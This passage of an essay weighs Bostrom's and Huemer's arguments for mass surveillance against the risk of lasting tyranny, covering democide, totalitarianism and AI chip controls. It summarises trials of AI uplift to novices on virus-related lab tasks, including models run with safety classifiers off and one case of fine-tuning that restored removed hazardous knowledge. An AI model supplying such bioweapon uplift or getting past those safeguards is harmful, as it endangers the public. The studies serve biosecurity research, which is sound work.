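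The alternatives might restrict liberty even more. Bostrom expects that if several cities had already suffered nuclear attacks, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Milder substitutes would be tagging only people on a list of suspects or barring them from dangerous equipment.

One country's surveillance would not protect it from a pandemic that someone released elsewhere. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. He therefore thinks some dangers would require a global authority that could compel every state to act. Under his hypothesis, that authority could be a single dominant superpower.

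Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build such a system after someone discovers a black ball. A reliable system would take years to set up, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new scientific result within days of its publication. He suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, perhaps designing it so that several independent bodies must approve each use. He accepts that even an unused system would create a risk of totalitarianism.

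### The conditions on Bostrom's claim

Readers can easily come away thinking that Bostrom recommends universal surveillance. His argument is more limited:

1. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and technological development continues, devastation is extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the semi-anarchic default condition.
2. To protect itself against black balls in general, civilisation would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance.
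3. Therefore the possibility that the hypothesis is true gives people a reason to strengthen both.

He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The reason in line 3 is only *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says little about the dangers of surveillance and global governance because he thinks people already know them well, and he does not decide whether the benefits outweigh them.

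He also limits the power he is discussing to the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. His argument does not support government use of the same cameras against unpopular opinions.

These conditions answer the charge that Bostrom is demanding a police state, but they also weaken the practical case. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 1 per cent chance of being true has only a hundredth as much reason to build the system as someone who is certain of it, and must weigh that reason against the drawbacks of watching everyone from the day the system is switched on. The hypothesis is also only that the dangerous capabilities will arrive "at some point", which could be next year or in five centuries. Bostrom gives no probability that the hypothesis is true or that the capabilities will arrive by any particular date.

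### Huemer's argument against his own side

Huemer makes fewer reservations. He had previously argued that people could live well without a state, and he published his new argument in the hope that readers would find a good response. He admits that he chose the word "tyranny" to attract readers. He is not defending concentration camps or a ban on criticising the government, but he thinks there may be a strong case for a fairly intrusive state. His reasoning is roughly this:

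1. As technology advances, people can produce larger effects with less money, time and expertise.
2. People can also use almost any powerful technology to do harm.
3. If technology continues to advance in this way, a single person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply and easily.
4. People are so diverse that at least one of 8 billion will want to do it.
5. Therefore, if everyone is free to use such technology, somebody will destroy humanity.

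A jet airliner illustrates the second line, because the fuel that carries passengers across an ocean can also destroy a building. Huemer also imagines a cheap genetic engineering device that lets an untrained person design a kitten, or a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. He thinks some people would already destroy everything if they knew how, and that the rest of us are alive because they don't, though he doesn't assume that people are evil by nature. He is almost certain that humanity would be gone within a year if every individual had that ability.

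Before he gives this argument, he explains why people should take even tiny risks of extinction seriously. He supposes that humanity could survive for another million years, with a population of 8 billion and an average life of 80 years:

8 billion × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion future lives

If a decision today had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, its expected cost would be:

100 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = 100 million lives

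Almost all of these would be lives that never began, rather than deaths. Huemer's conclusion about freedom does not depend on counting them. If he is right that anyone with the technology could destroy humanity and that somebody would, 8 billion living people would almost certainly die, which would be reason enough to act. The number of future lives matters when the risk is tiny. Whether such large numbers should then outweigh everything else is a separate question.

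Huemer thinks targeted restrictions, which limit a specific dangerous material, technique or activity, have worked because very few technologies, chiefly nuclear weapons, could kill millions. In future there may be many more, and governments may not foresee what they need to control. They may also not foresee which defences they need, and he thinks defence tends to cost more than attack. That leaves monitoring everyone at all times, especially government officials.

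Huemer's readers suggested other solutions. One proposed monitoring dangerous machines rather than people, but Huemer expected that users would disable or disconnect the software. Others hoped that humanity would spread to other planets before anyone could destroy it. He replied that, at a casual glance, technology that could kill everyone on Earth looks much closer than permanent settlements elsewhere.

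Another reader doubted that a technology would go from harmless to world-ending overnight. People would probably see smaller disasters first and could tighten controls then. This is a serious objection to giving up liberty now, but it is weaker for a contagious disease, because the first successful attack might also be the worst.

The third line of Huemer's argument is also less certain than it looks, because technology in general can become cheaper and more powerful without every dangerous capability reaching every person. Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as Bostrom notes, nobody believes that any private group has ever had one. The physics is widely known, but the materials are still hard to make, and governments guard them. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, also doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to homemade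 mass destruction, and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it.

### Changing people's motives

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu would try to reduce the number of people who want to do great harm. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups, where people cared mostly about those close to them and could injure only a few others. Modern technology has given people far more power without improving their motives to match. They therefore favour moral enhancement, which means better moral education and, if scientists can develop safe methods, drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They also accept that states may need to watch people more closely.

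In a 2008 article, Persson and Savulescu argued that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. The bioethicist John Harris objected that it would take away people's freedom to do wrong, and with it the value of choosing to do right. Persson and Savulescu replied that a deeply kind person may be unable to commit murder, yet nobody thinks this makes the person unfree. That is a good reply about the kind person, but when people become kind by growing up in a loving family, no government has chosen their character. A state with the power to choose its citizens' character would dominate them even if they all later approved of the result.

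Bostrom and Huemer both doubt that it would work well enough. Huemer points out that evolution has given people a strong desire to survive, and that every culture teaches them not to kill, yet some people still commit suicide or murder. These influences make such acts rare, but he does not think they could make them rare enough if 8 billion people could each destroy humanity.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would require. Suppose a thousand people are willing to attack, and the number required is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Cutting the number of willing people to 500 prevents disaster only if more than 500 are required. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 500 to 1,000 is about a tenth of the distance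 from 1 to 1,000, so the risk falls by about 10 per cent. If a million people were willing and the number required could be anywhere from 1 to a million, a range twice as wide on that scale, halving the number willing would reduce the risk by about 5 per cent.

Improving people's motives would help more if only a small, known group were able to kill millions. For example, a laboratory could screen its staff during the first years of a dangerous technique, before it became easy enough for outsiders to use. A slightly kinder population might also cooperate better on other safeguards.

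### How many people would do it

Both arguments need only a few people to want mass death, but how few depends on how many people have the means. Suppose *N* people could each carry out a devastating attack, and each has the same independent probability *q* of doing so in a given year. The probability of at least one attack is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

| People with the means | *q* is one in a million | *q* is one in a billion |
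|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | almost 100% | 99.97% |

If everyone has the means, the exact value of *q* hardly matters to Huemer's argument, because disaster would follow within a year even if only one person in a billion had the motive. But if only 10,000 specialists have the means, *q* matters a great deal, and so does a policy that keeps their number from growing. Real attackers would not act independently, since one might inspire others, but this makes little difference if the first attack is enough to cause a catastrophe.

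No one has good data on *q*. Airline pilots offer a rough comparison, because each of them could kill a planeload of people. Investigators blamed pilots for deliberately crashing about five passenger airliners in the three decades to 2020, although some of those findings are disputed. An average of around 200,000 airline pilots were working at a time, so this is about one crash per million years of pilots' work. Airlines screen their pilots, so the rate in the whole population might be higher. But these pilots apparently wanted to die and were willing to kill their passengers too, which is different from wanting to kill humanity. If only one in ten thousand people who would crash an airliner would also try to kill humanity, *q* would be one in ten billion. With 8 billion people able to act, the chance of an attack would still be about 55 per cent a year.

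Some groups have certainly wanted to kill on a huge scale, but they have fallen far short of doing so. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed just over a dozen people.

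### Whether attack stays cheaper than defence

Huemer's main evidence that defence cannot keep up with attack comes from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union was considering a missile defence system, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the United States would respond by building more missiles. Each additional missile cost less than the defences needed to stop it, so the Soviet Union gave up the idea.

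That reasoning depends on two superpowers having similar budgets. A government facing a lone attacker can afford to spend a million times as much. Cost ratios can also change. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled invasions and cyberattacks in which both sides spend more over time. They found that additional spending helps the attacker when both sides spend little, and the defender when both spend a lot.

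A society can stop an outbreak without protecting everyone. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once vaccines, clean air and isolation prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. But a new disease could kill a great many people before anyone had a vaccine.

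Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies, such as disease monitoring and air filtration, and slowing down dangerous ones. He doubts that this would be enough if attack kept a permanent advantage over defence. Nuclear weapons may be an example, since there may never be a way to make a nuclear explosion harmless to a city. Attack therefore probably has the advantage for some technologies, but Huemer has not shown that it does for all of them. Disease monitoring and air filtration would also take away much less liberty than continuous surveillance.

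### What novices can do in a laboratory

Bostrom and Huemer both use homemade viruses as an example, so one way to test how close their scenarios are to reality is to see what untrained people can do in a biology laboratory. Researchers have begun doing this because they worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could supply the expertise these people lack.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in for a dangerous virus. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use leading large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, with their safety classifiers switched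 off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent without AI), and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range of plausible values included no benefit.

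The trial offers some reassurance about AI, but nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. The participants had advantages that a lone attacker would lack, including a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. They also did not have to find, grow or release anything that could cause a pandemic.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer evidence is less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. Many participants had followed wrong advice from the AI, so poor hand skills were not the only reason they failed. They also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes, and suggest a new trial could find a larger benefit from AI.

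AI already helps much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

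Results for the newest models in real laboratories are still scarce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from one of two models. They did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory that did test novices at the bench. However, Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies had ten participants at most or covered only short tasks.

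Biologists disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience would hinder an attacker. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), argue that people can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks, and that only expert judgment takes years. They think a dangerous project might need only the basic techniques. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that making a working virus is harder than it sounds. According to the article, nobody can learn to troubleshoot a failed experiment from a textbook alone.

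Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and conclude that AI helps mainly with digital rather than physical tasks. They found no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. None of this evidence suggests that an ordinary person can now kill millions, as the Type 1 scenario requires. But the field is changing quickly, and a group with some training and money would start well ahead of the novices in these trials.

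### Whether controlling a few materials is enough

A would-be attacker still needs materials and equipment, which governments can control as well as people. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule. Bostrom had proposed that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, so that nobody could buy a machine to make it themselves. He also suggested background checks for staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists.

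These measures have gaps. Automated and desktop machines are making DNA synthesis more widely available. Companies that screen orders have often looked for similarity to known hazards, so they may miss an unfamiliar design. Developers have tried to keep dangerous information out of biological AI models, but in one case researchers used further training to restore some of what was missing. A survey that Chan and colleagues cite found that 61.5 per cent of the biological AI tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The United States vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but, as Bostrom points out, an attacker could look for a country with weaker rules.

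Several imperfect barriers can together provide strong protection. If four barriers each stop nine attackers in ten and fail independently, only one attacker in 10,000 gets through. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the research organisation RAND recommends layering restricted access, screening, detection of misuse, and deterrence, because no single safeguard is enough. With eight capable attackers, the chance that at least one gets through all four barriers is about 0.08 per cent, but with 8,000 it is about 55 per cent.

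Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures like these, but warns that they would cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time. Universal surveillance does not require anyone to predict which material or technique will become dangerous. But a freedom tag restricts everyone, all day, rather than the few thousand laboratories restricted by a licensing rule for DNA machines. Bostrom and Huemer give governments a reason to choose the tag only where an attacker would not need any supplier, machine or material that a narrower rule could control.

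## Whether a protecting state becomes the greater danger

Bostrom and Huemer both think that protecting humanity from a few dangerous people might require a state that watches everyone. Locke's *Second Treatise* gives the classic objection to seeking safety this way. An absolute monarch's subjects, Locke writes, have laws and judges to protect them from one another, but if they ask what protects them from the monarch, his supporters answer that merely asking deserves death. Locke thought it absurd to suppose people would leave the state of nature on such terms, taking care to avoid "Pole-Cats, or Foxes" but thinking it safety "to be devoured by Lions".

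He also warned against treating good policing as proof of a ruler's goodwill. A farmer stops his animals from injuring one another because he profits from their work, and a monarch may keep order among his subjects for the same reason. A low crime rate therefore shows little about how safe people are from their government. Huemer writes that the communist countries of the Soviet bloc had very little crime because everyone feared the state. One of his readers doubted the official figures and added that they left out the state's crimes against its people.

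Locke thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than at the mercy of 100,000 separate men. The commander's character is no more reliable than anyone else's, but his force is 100,000 times as great. If one person in a hundred is vicious, about 1,000 of the separate men will be, and the other 99,000 can band together against them. The commander has only a 1 per cent chance of being vicious, but if he is, nobody can resist him.

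This reasoning assumes that one man on his own can do little damage, and Huemer expects technology to change that. If each of the 100,000 had a weapon that could destroy humanity, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of wanting to use it, the chance that at least one of them would want to would be about 63 per cent. If only the commander had the weapon, and he was no more likely than the others to want to use it, the chance would be 0.001 per cent. People would then be safer under the commander. But the calculation treats him as an average person, although people who want to dominate others may be especially keen to get his job. It also leaves out the danger that he would use the weapon to rule humanity instead of destroying it.

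### Killing by governments

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel used the word "democide" for murder by governments, which includes genocide and mass killing but not deaths in combat. In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) estimated that democide killed about 169 million people in the twentieth century, including 61.9 million killed by the Soviet Union. According to *Rummel's Law*, an encyclopedia article, he thought that all the century's wars killed about 41 million people in combat.

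Private murder was probably a much smaller danger. The world's homicide rate has recently been about 6 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a population averaging 3 billion would have suffered about 18 million murders in a century. This is a rough guide, since nobody has good homicide figures for most of the world before 1950.

Rummel's total later rose, largely because he changed his mind about what to count. Marginal Revolution's *Democide* (2005) reproduces his announcement that two books had led him to revise it. They were Jung Chang's *Wild Swans* and the biography of Mao Zedong that she wrote with Jon Halliday. He had previously counted none of the deaths in China's famine of 1958 to 1962 as murder. On his web page *20th Century Democide*, he counted 38 million of them. He also added 50 million deaths in European and other colonies, where his earlier figure had been 870,000. By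 then his starting total was 174 million, so the new one was:

174 million + 38 million + 50 million = 262 million

His new judgment about the famine alone raised the total by more than a fifth. That judgment depends on whether a government that takes grain from starving peasants has murdered them or followed a disastrous policy, and on how much Mao knew. Several specialists on China also think Chang and Halliday's biography is unreliable.

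Other critics object to Rummel's methods. He relied mostly on other people's published accounts, and his figures for communist governments are higher than most scholars'. The historian Timothy Snyder wrote in 2011 that the Soviet Union under Stalin deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or about 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. If 9 million replaced Rummel's whole Soviet figure, which also covers the years before and after Stalin, his 1994 total would still be about 116 million. The exact number is very uncertain, but governments almost certainly murdered far more people in the twentieth century than private criminals did.

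These figures do not show that people would have been safer without governments. Pinker's estimates, though disputed, put the rate of violent death even higher in stateless societies. Locke objected only to rulers whom nobody could restrain. Rummel similarly thought that governments killed fewer people the more their power was "diffused, checked, and balanced" (*The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel*).

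The colonial deaths complicate his claim, because some of the governments responsible had elected parliaments at home. Most people in their colonies could not vote for those parliaments or sue the officials who ruled them. Checks on power seem to protect mainly the people who can use them. This matters for any global surveillance system that a few powerful countries might run, since most of the people watched would have no vote in those countries.

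### How tyrannies have ended

The number of past killings may also be a poor guide to the worst that a state could do in future. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan attributes more than 100 million civilian deaths to totalitarian governments, which try to control every part of their subjects' lives. He adds that these governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A regime with better methods of control might kill far fewer people and last far longer.

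Most totalitarian regimes have survived for only a few decades. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term in its title for a totalitarian regime that stays in power for centuries or millennia. If such a regime ruled the whole world and never fell, it would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

In a 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter, Caplan asks whether past regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's rule lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power there in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce a market economy.

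In the Soviet and Chinese cases, the change came after a committed leader died and a less committed one replaced him. Caplan thinks foreign countries help explain why this happens. A totalitarian state has to keep up with its rivals, so it must let some officials learn what those rivals are doing. These officials find out that people elsewhere live better, and one of them may eventually take over. If the state isolates them instead, it keeps their loyalty but falls dangerously behind. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites Khrushchev's de-Stalinisation as an example of a regime relaxing its control.

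A future regime might be able to escape each of these pressures:

| What has weakened past tyrannies | How a future regime might prevent it |
|---|---|
| A new leader believes in the system less than the old one did | Surveillance identifies doubters before they can rise, or medicine keeps the old leader alive for much longer |
| Foreign rivals defeat the regime or outcompete it | One government rules the world, or every government is totalitarian |
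| News spreads that people elsewhere live better | The state monitors all communication, or there is no freer country for anyone to hear about |

Bostrom's remedies, near-perfect policing and strong global governance, overlap with the developments Caplan fears most, so a state that adopted them to prevent one existential catastrophe could make another more likely.

Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country is left. He admits that these numbers are guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how much he relies on rival states to bring tyrannies down.

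To last that long, a regime would need to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. 80,000 Hours notes that no totalitarian state has come close to doing this, but thinks that advanced AI, autonomous weapons and new methods of surveillance could enable a powerful one to do it.

One of Caplan's readers suggested that a world government would be less likely to become a dictatorship, because it would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for seizing more power. But a government that existed to stop a few hidden people from destroying humanity would always have a frightening enemy to point to. Another reader observed that politicians already ignore constitutions, and would ignore them more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

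### Weighing one danger against the other

If a surveillance regime would reduce one risk and increase another, it is natural to compare them. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that over the next century a regime would reduce the chance that private individuals cause a catastrophe from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 1 per cent to 6 per cent. Let *C* be how bad the catastrophe would be and *T* how bad the tyranny would be. The regime is then worthwhile only if:

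0.04 × *C* > 0.05 × *T*

Dividing both sides by 0.05 × *C* shows that *T* must be less than 0.8 times *C*. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the regime does more harm than good, because it raises the combined chance of disaster from 6 to 7 per cent. Other inputs give very different answers:

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance of lasting tyranny | Worthwhile only if tyranny is less than |
|---|---|---|
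| 5% falls to 1% | 1% rises to 6% | 0.8 times as bad |
| 5% falls to 1% | 1% rises to 3% | 2 times as bad |
| 5% falls to 1% | 1% rises to 11% | 0.4 times as bad |
| 20% falls to 4% | 1% rises to 6% | 3.2 times as bad |
| 0.5% falls to 0.1% | 1% rises to 6% | 0.08 times as bad |

Nobody can measure these probabilities well, because no private group has ever caused a catastrophe on this scale and no tyranny has ever ruled the world. The two effects are probably connected, since a state that can find and stop almost every secret plot to release a virus can probably do the same to secret plots to overthrow it. A weaker state would pose less danger of lasting tyranny, but would also catch fewer attackers.

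Judging which outcome would be worse is just as hard. If the catastrophe killed 15 per cent of humanity and the survivors recovered within a century, a tyranny lasting thousands of years might be many times worse. If it killed everyone, the comparison depends on what life under the tyranny would be like. Someone who thinks most of its subjects would still have lives worth living might prefer it to extinction, while someone who expects it to cause vast suffering might think it worse.

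The inequality also leaves out the liberty that everyone would lose while the regime was working as intended. If that loss were as bad as a 1 per cent chance of the catastrophe, tyranny would have to be less than 0.6 times as bad as the catastrophe for the regime to be worthwhile. The inequality also counts only catastrophes that private individuals cause. Huemer points out that an American president controls about 4,000 nuclear weapons and may legally launch a first strike at any time, for any reason, and watching private citizens would not prevent such a strike.

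Estimates this uncertain cannot justify a permanent regime with much confidence, nor can they rule one out, but they are a reason to prefer reversible measures. If a government bans a laboratory technique because it overestimates the danger from private attackers, a later government can lift the ban. But if it underestimates the danger of tyranny and builds a regime that nobody can remove, there may be no later government to correct the mistake.

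### Watching and dividing the state

The constant monitoring that Huemer describes would cover government officials above all. If citizens could see what these officials were doing, the officials would find it harder to plan a seizure of power or use the system against their critics.

One of his readers went further and argued that people do not need privacy at all, since hunter-gatherers lived without it and were not oppressed. But members of a small band can all watch one another, and none of them commands a police force. In a modern state, a citizen who records an official breaking the law still needs police, a prosecutor and a court that are willing to act, and the recording will not help if the official controls all three. Officials would also have good reasons to keep some of their work secret, because a dangerous person could learn how to avoid detection by watching them.

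Locke's solution was to divide and limit power. He wanted an elected assembly to make the laws and its members to then return to living under them like everyone else, because a permanent assembly or a single ruler might develop interests of its own. He also thought a power should extend no further than its purpose requires. In his example, a sergeant may order a soldier to march towards a cannon but may not take a penny of the soldier's money, because taking it does nothing to save the army. By the same reasoning, a power to watch laboratories for dangerous viruses would not entitle officials to look for tax evasion or plans to hold a protest.

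The sergeant obeys this limit because someone else can punish him. A surveillance agency likewise needs outsiders who can refuse its requests, inspect its records and dismiss its leaders. But each additional approval the agency needs makes it more likely that a genuine request will be rejected. Suppose three independent bodies must approve any use of the system, and each would approve one abusive request in ten and wrongly reject one genuine request in twenty. Together they would approve only one abusive request in a thousand, but they would also block about 14 per cent of genuine requests. That failure rate might be acceptable in ordinary policing, but it would be very dangerous if the genuine requests concerned people about to release a deadly virus.

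The low figure for abuse also depends on the three bodies being independent. If one party appoints all their members, three approvals may be little better than one. Within a single country, voters, journalists and the threat of people leaving can help keep such bodies honest. Under a world government, nobody could leave and no foreign state could help the opposition.

Another of Huemer's readers argued that the state is the best tool yet found for destroying whole peoples, and is therefore an existential risk itself. Huemer replied that this was certainly true, but that individuals were still dangerous too, and he wanted a solution to every existential risk. The reader answered that there might not be one, and that a strong state could be worse than nothing.

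Huemer is right that recognizing the danger from the state does not remove the danger from individuals. If cheap technology really would let anyone destroy humanity, it would not be enough to point out that governments are dangerous. But his reply does not show that people should accept an intrusive state, because such a state could add more risk than it removes. Governments should therefore look first for measures that reduce both dangers, such as vaccines and clean indoor air, which protect people from viruses without giving officials much power over them.

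### Restraining the development of AI

The same disagreement has arisen over whether governments should limit AI development. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila interviews David Krueger, a researcher who helped establish the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute. Krueger thinks that human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. He wants enforceable international limits on what AI systems can do, and suggests that the most reliable method would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Mattila describes himself as sceptical of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach.

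Critics of strict controls on AI chips argue that they could lead to irreversible tyranny. Supporters often compare the chips with uranium, which governments already control. But uranium has only two main uses, in bombs and in power stations, so inspectors can track it without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have a vast range of uses, and the critics doubt that anyone can single out dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else. Whoever controlled the world's supply would also hold great power. The critics think this is especially risky while many democracies are weakening, because a leader could use the controls to stay in office permanently. They can still accept narrower rules, such as some limits on exports and a requirement that sellers check who their customers are.

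The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, shares some of these fears but still supports restraint. He argues that making AI safe takes time. If nobody knows how to control AI by the time developers build systems that could destroy humanity, people who oppose any slowdown have no plan for survival. He estimates that other existential risks amount to about 0.1 per cent a year. If safe AI would remove those risks, delaying it by a year adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by more than that.

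This calculation assumes that governments could start and stop the restraint wisely, without harmful side effects. Carlsmith worries mainly that they could not, and that restraint would concentrate power. If each year of restraint also added 0.5 percentage points to the risk of an equally bad tyranny, it would have to reduce the danger from AI by more than 0.6 points to be worthwhile.

He is much less worried about regulation within one country. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and a government could approve AI systems in the same way, leaving several companies to compete. Rival countries have no neutral regulator that both would trust with their technical secrets. Governments might therefore be tempted to merge all advanced AI work into one project, or to let a single country use its military dominance to stop everyone else.

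Enforcement would also become more intrusive over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader paused, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years. To stop it, governments would have to restrict research as well as chips. Doing this reliably around the world would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds extremely frightening. He thinks controls on computing power alone might work for a few years, but probably not for decades.

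Restraint could be easier if countries do not need to force it on one another. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country that builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction. Its rival has a 60 per cent chance, and the risk is only 10 per cent if neither hurries to build it. Each country may then want to hurry if the other hurries and hold back if the other holds back. This is the assurance game again, and the countries might reach the better outcome by building trust. But a government that did not believe in the danger would hurry whatever the others did.

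Carlsmith also considers how AI, without restraint, could concentrate power in a few companies or governments. A slowdown might give societies time to prevent that, but democracies that slow down on their own could lose their lead to authoritarian states. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring openness and setting dates on which powers expire. He concludes that governments should make sure they can restrain AI, but accepts that a particular plan for doing so might cause more harm than it prevents.

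Governments may not have long to acquire that ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how they could lose it. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that would ban training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power and keep most AI chips in data centres that inspectors can monitor. Governments would also track new chips, restrict some research and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

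Restraining AI becomes much harder once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can be enough to run it. A developer could claim to have deleted the model, but nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain. Governments would have to monitor small groups of chips as well as large data centres. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. He adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so a government that waits for clear evidence may wait too long.

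He wants governments to track chips, keep their production concentrated, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and develop ways to monitor chip use without intruding too far, but he does not ask for an immediate halt. The monitoring methods are still prototypes at best. If they prove unreliable, countries may demand to see everything that runs on one another's chips, the kind of intrusion the critics fear.

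Someone who fears tyranny more than AI might still support early measures if the alternative is harsher control later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tracking chips now would add half a percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny, while a surveillance regime built in a panic would add five. If tracking made that regime unnecessary, it would lower the overall risk of tyranny as long as the chance of the regime was otherwise above one in ten. The critics could reply that tracking might instead make a harsh regime easier to build. Barnett himself writes that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to halt it, and his plan includes chips that would stop working unless they reported their location. A later government could use those chips to decide who was allowed to use AI.

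## Whether catastrophic stakes justify any limit on liberty

Even a government that never abused its powers would have trouble knowing when to stop restricting people. Some danger always remains, so there is always a safety reason for one more restriction. If the danger is human extinction, that reason may outweigh any argument for the liberty at stake. Someone who accepts a ban on homemade viruses because it might prevent extinction may then have no grounds for refusing a camera in every bedroom, if the cameras would also make extinction slightly less likely.

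### How much control is best

A simple model shows when this happens. Let control *x* run from 0 (none) to 1 (total). Without any control, the probability of a catastrophe is *R*, and control lowers it to *R*·e^(−*kx*), where a higher *k* means more effective control. Let *V* be how bad the catastrophe would be, and *c* the value, in the same units, of the liberty people would lose under total control. The expected loss is then:

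*L*(*x*) = *RV*·e^(−*kx*) + *cx*

More control is worthwhile as long as it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second. The two effects balance when:

*x* = ln(*kRV*/*c*) / *k*

The answer depends on *RV*/*c*, the expected harm with no control divided by the cost of total control. With *k* = 10, the results are:

| *RV*/*c* | Best level of control | Share of the original risk that remains |
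|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 (the formula gives 1.61) | 0.005% |

At ordinary stakes, there is a stopping point short of total control, where removing more of the remaining risk would sacrifice too much liberty. Each tenfold rise in the stakes moves this point up by only 0.23, but the scale of control ends at 1, so total control is best once *RV*/*c* passes about 2,200. When *RV*/*c* is 1,000,000, even the last step towards total control is worth about 450 times the liberty it takes away.

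Counting future people can easily raise the ratio that far. Huemer's figure of 100 trillion future lives is 12,500 times the number of people now alive. Someone who would choose a level of 0.23 when counting only the living would choose total control if they gave future people equal weight.

The model reaches this result because it assumes that:

- more control always reduces the risk, and never creates a comparable danger;
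- lost lives and lost liberty have a common measure;
- the last step of control costs no more than the first;
- a loss a thousand times as large is a thousand times as bad, however unlikely it is;
- the cost in liberty stays the same when the number of future people grows.

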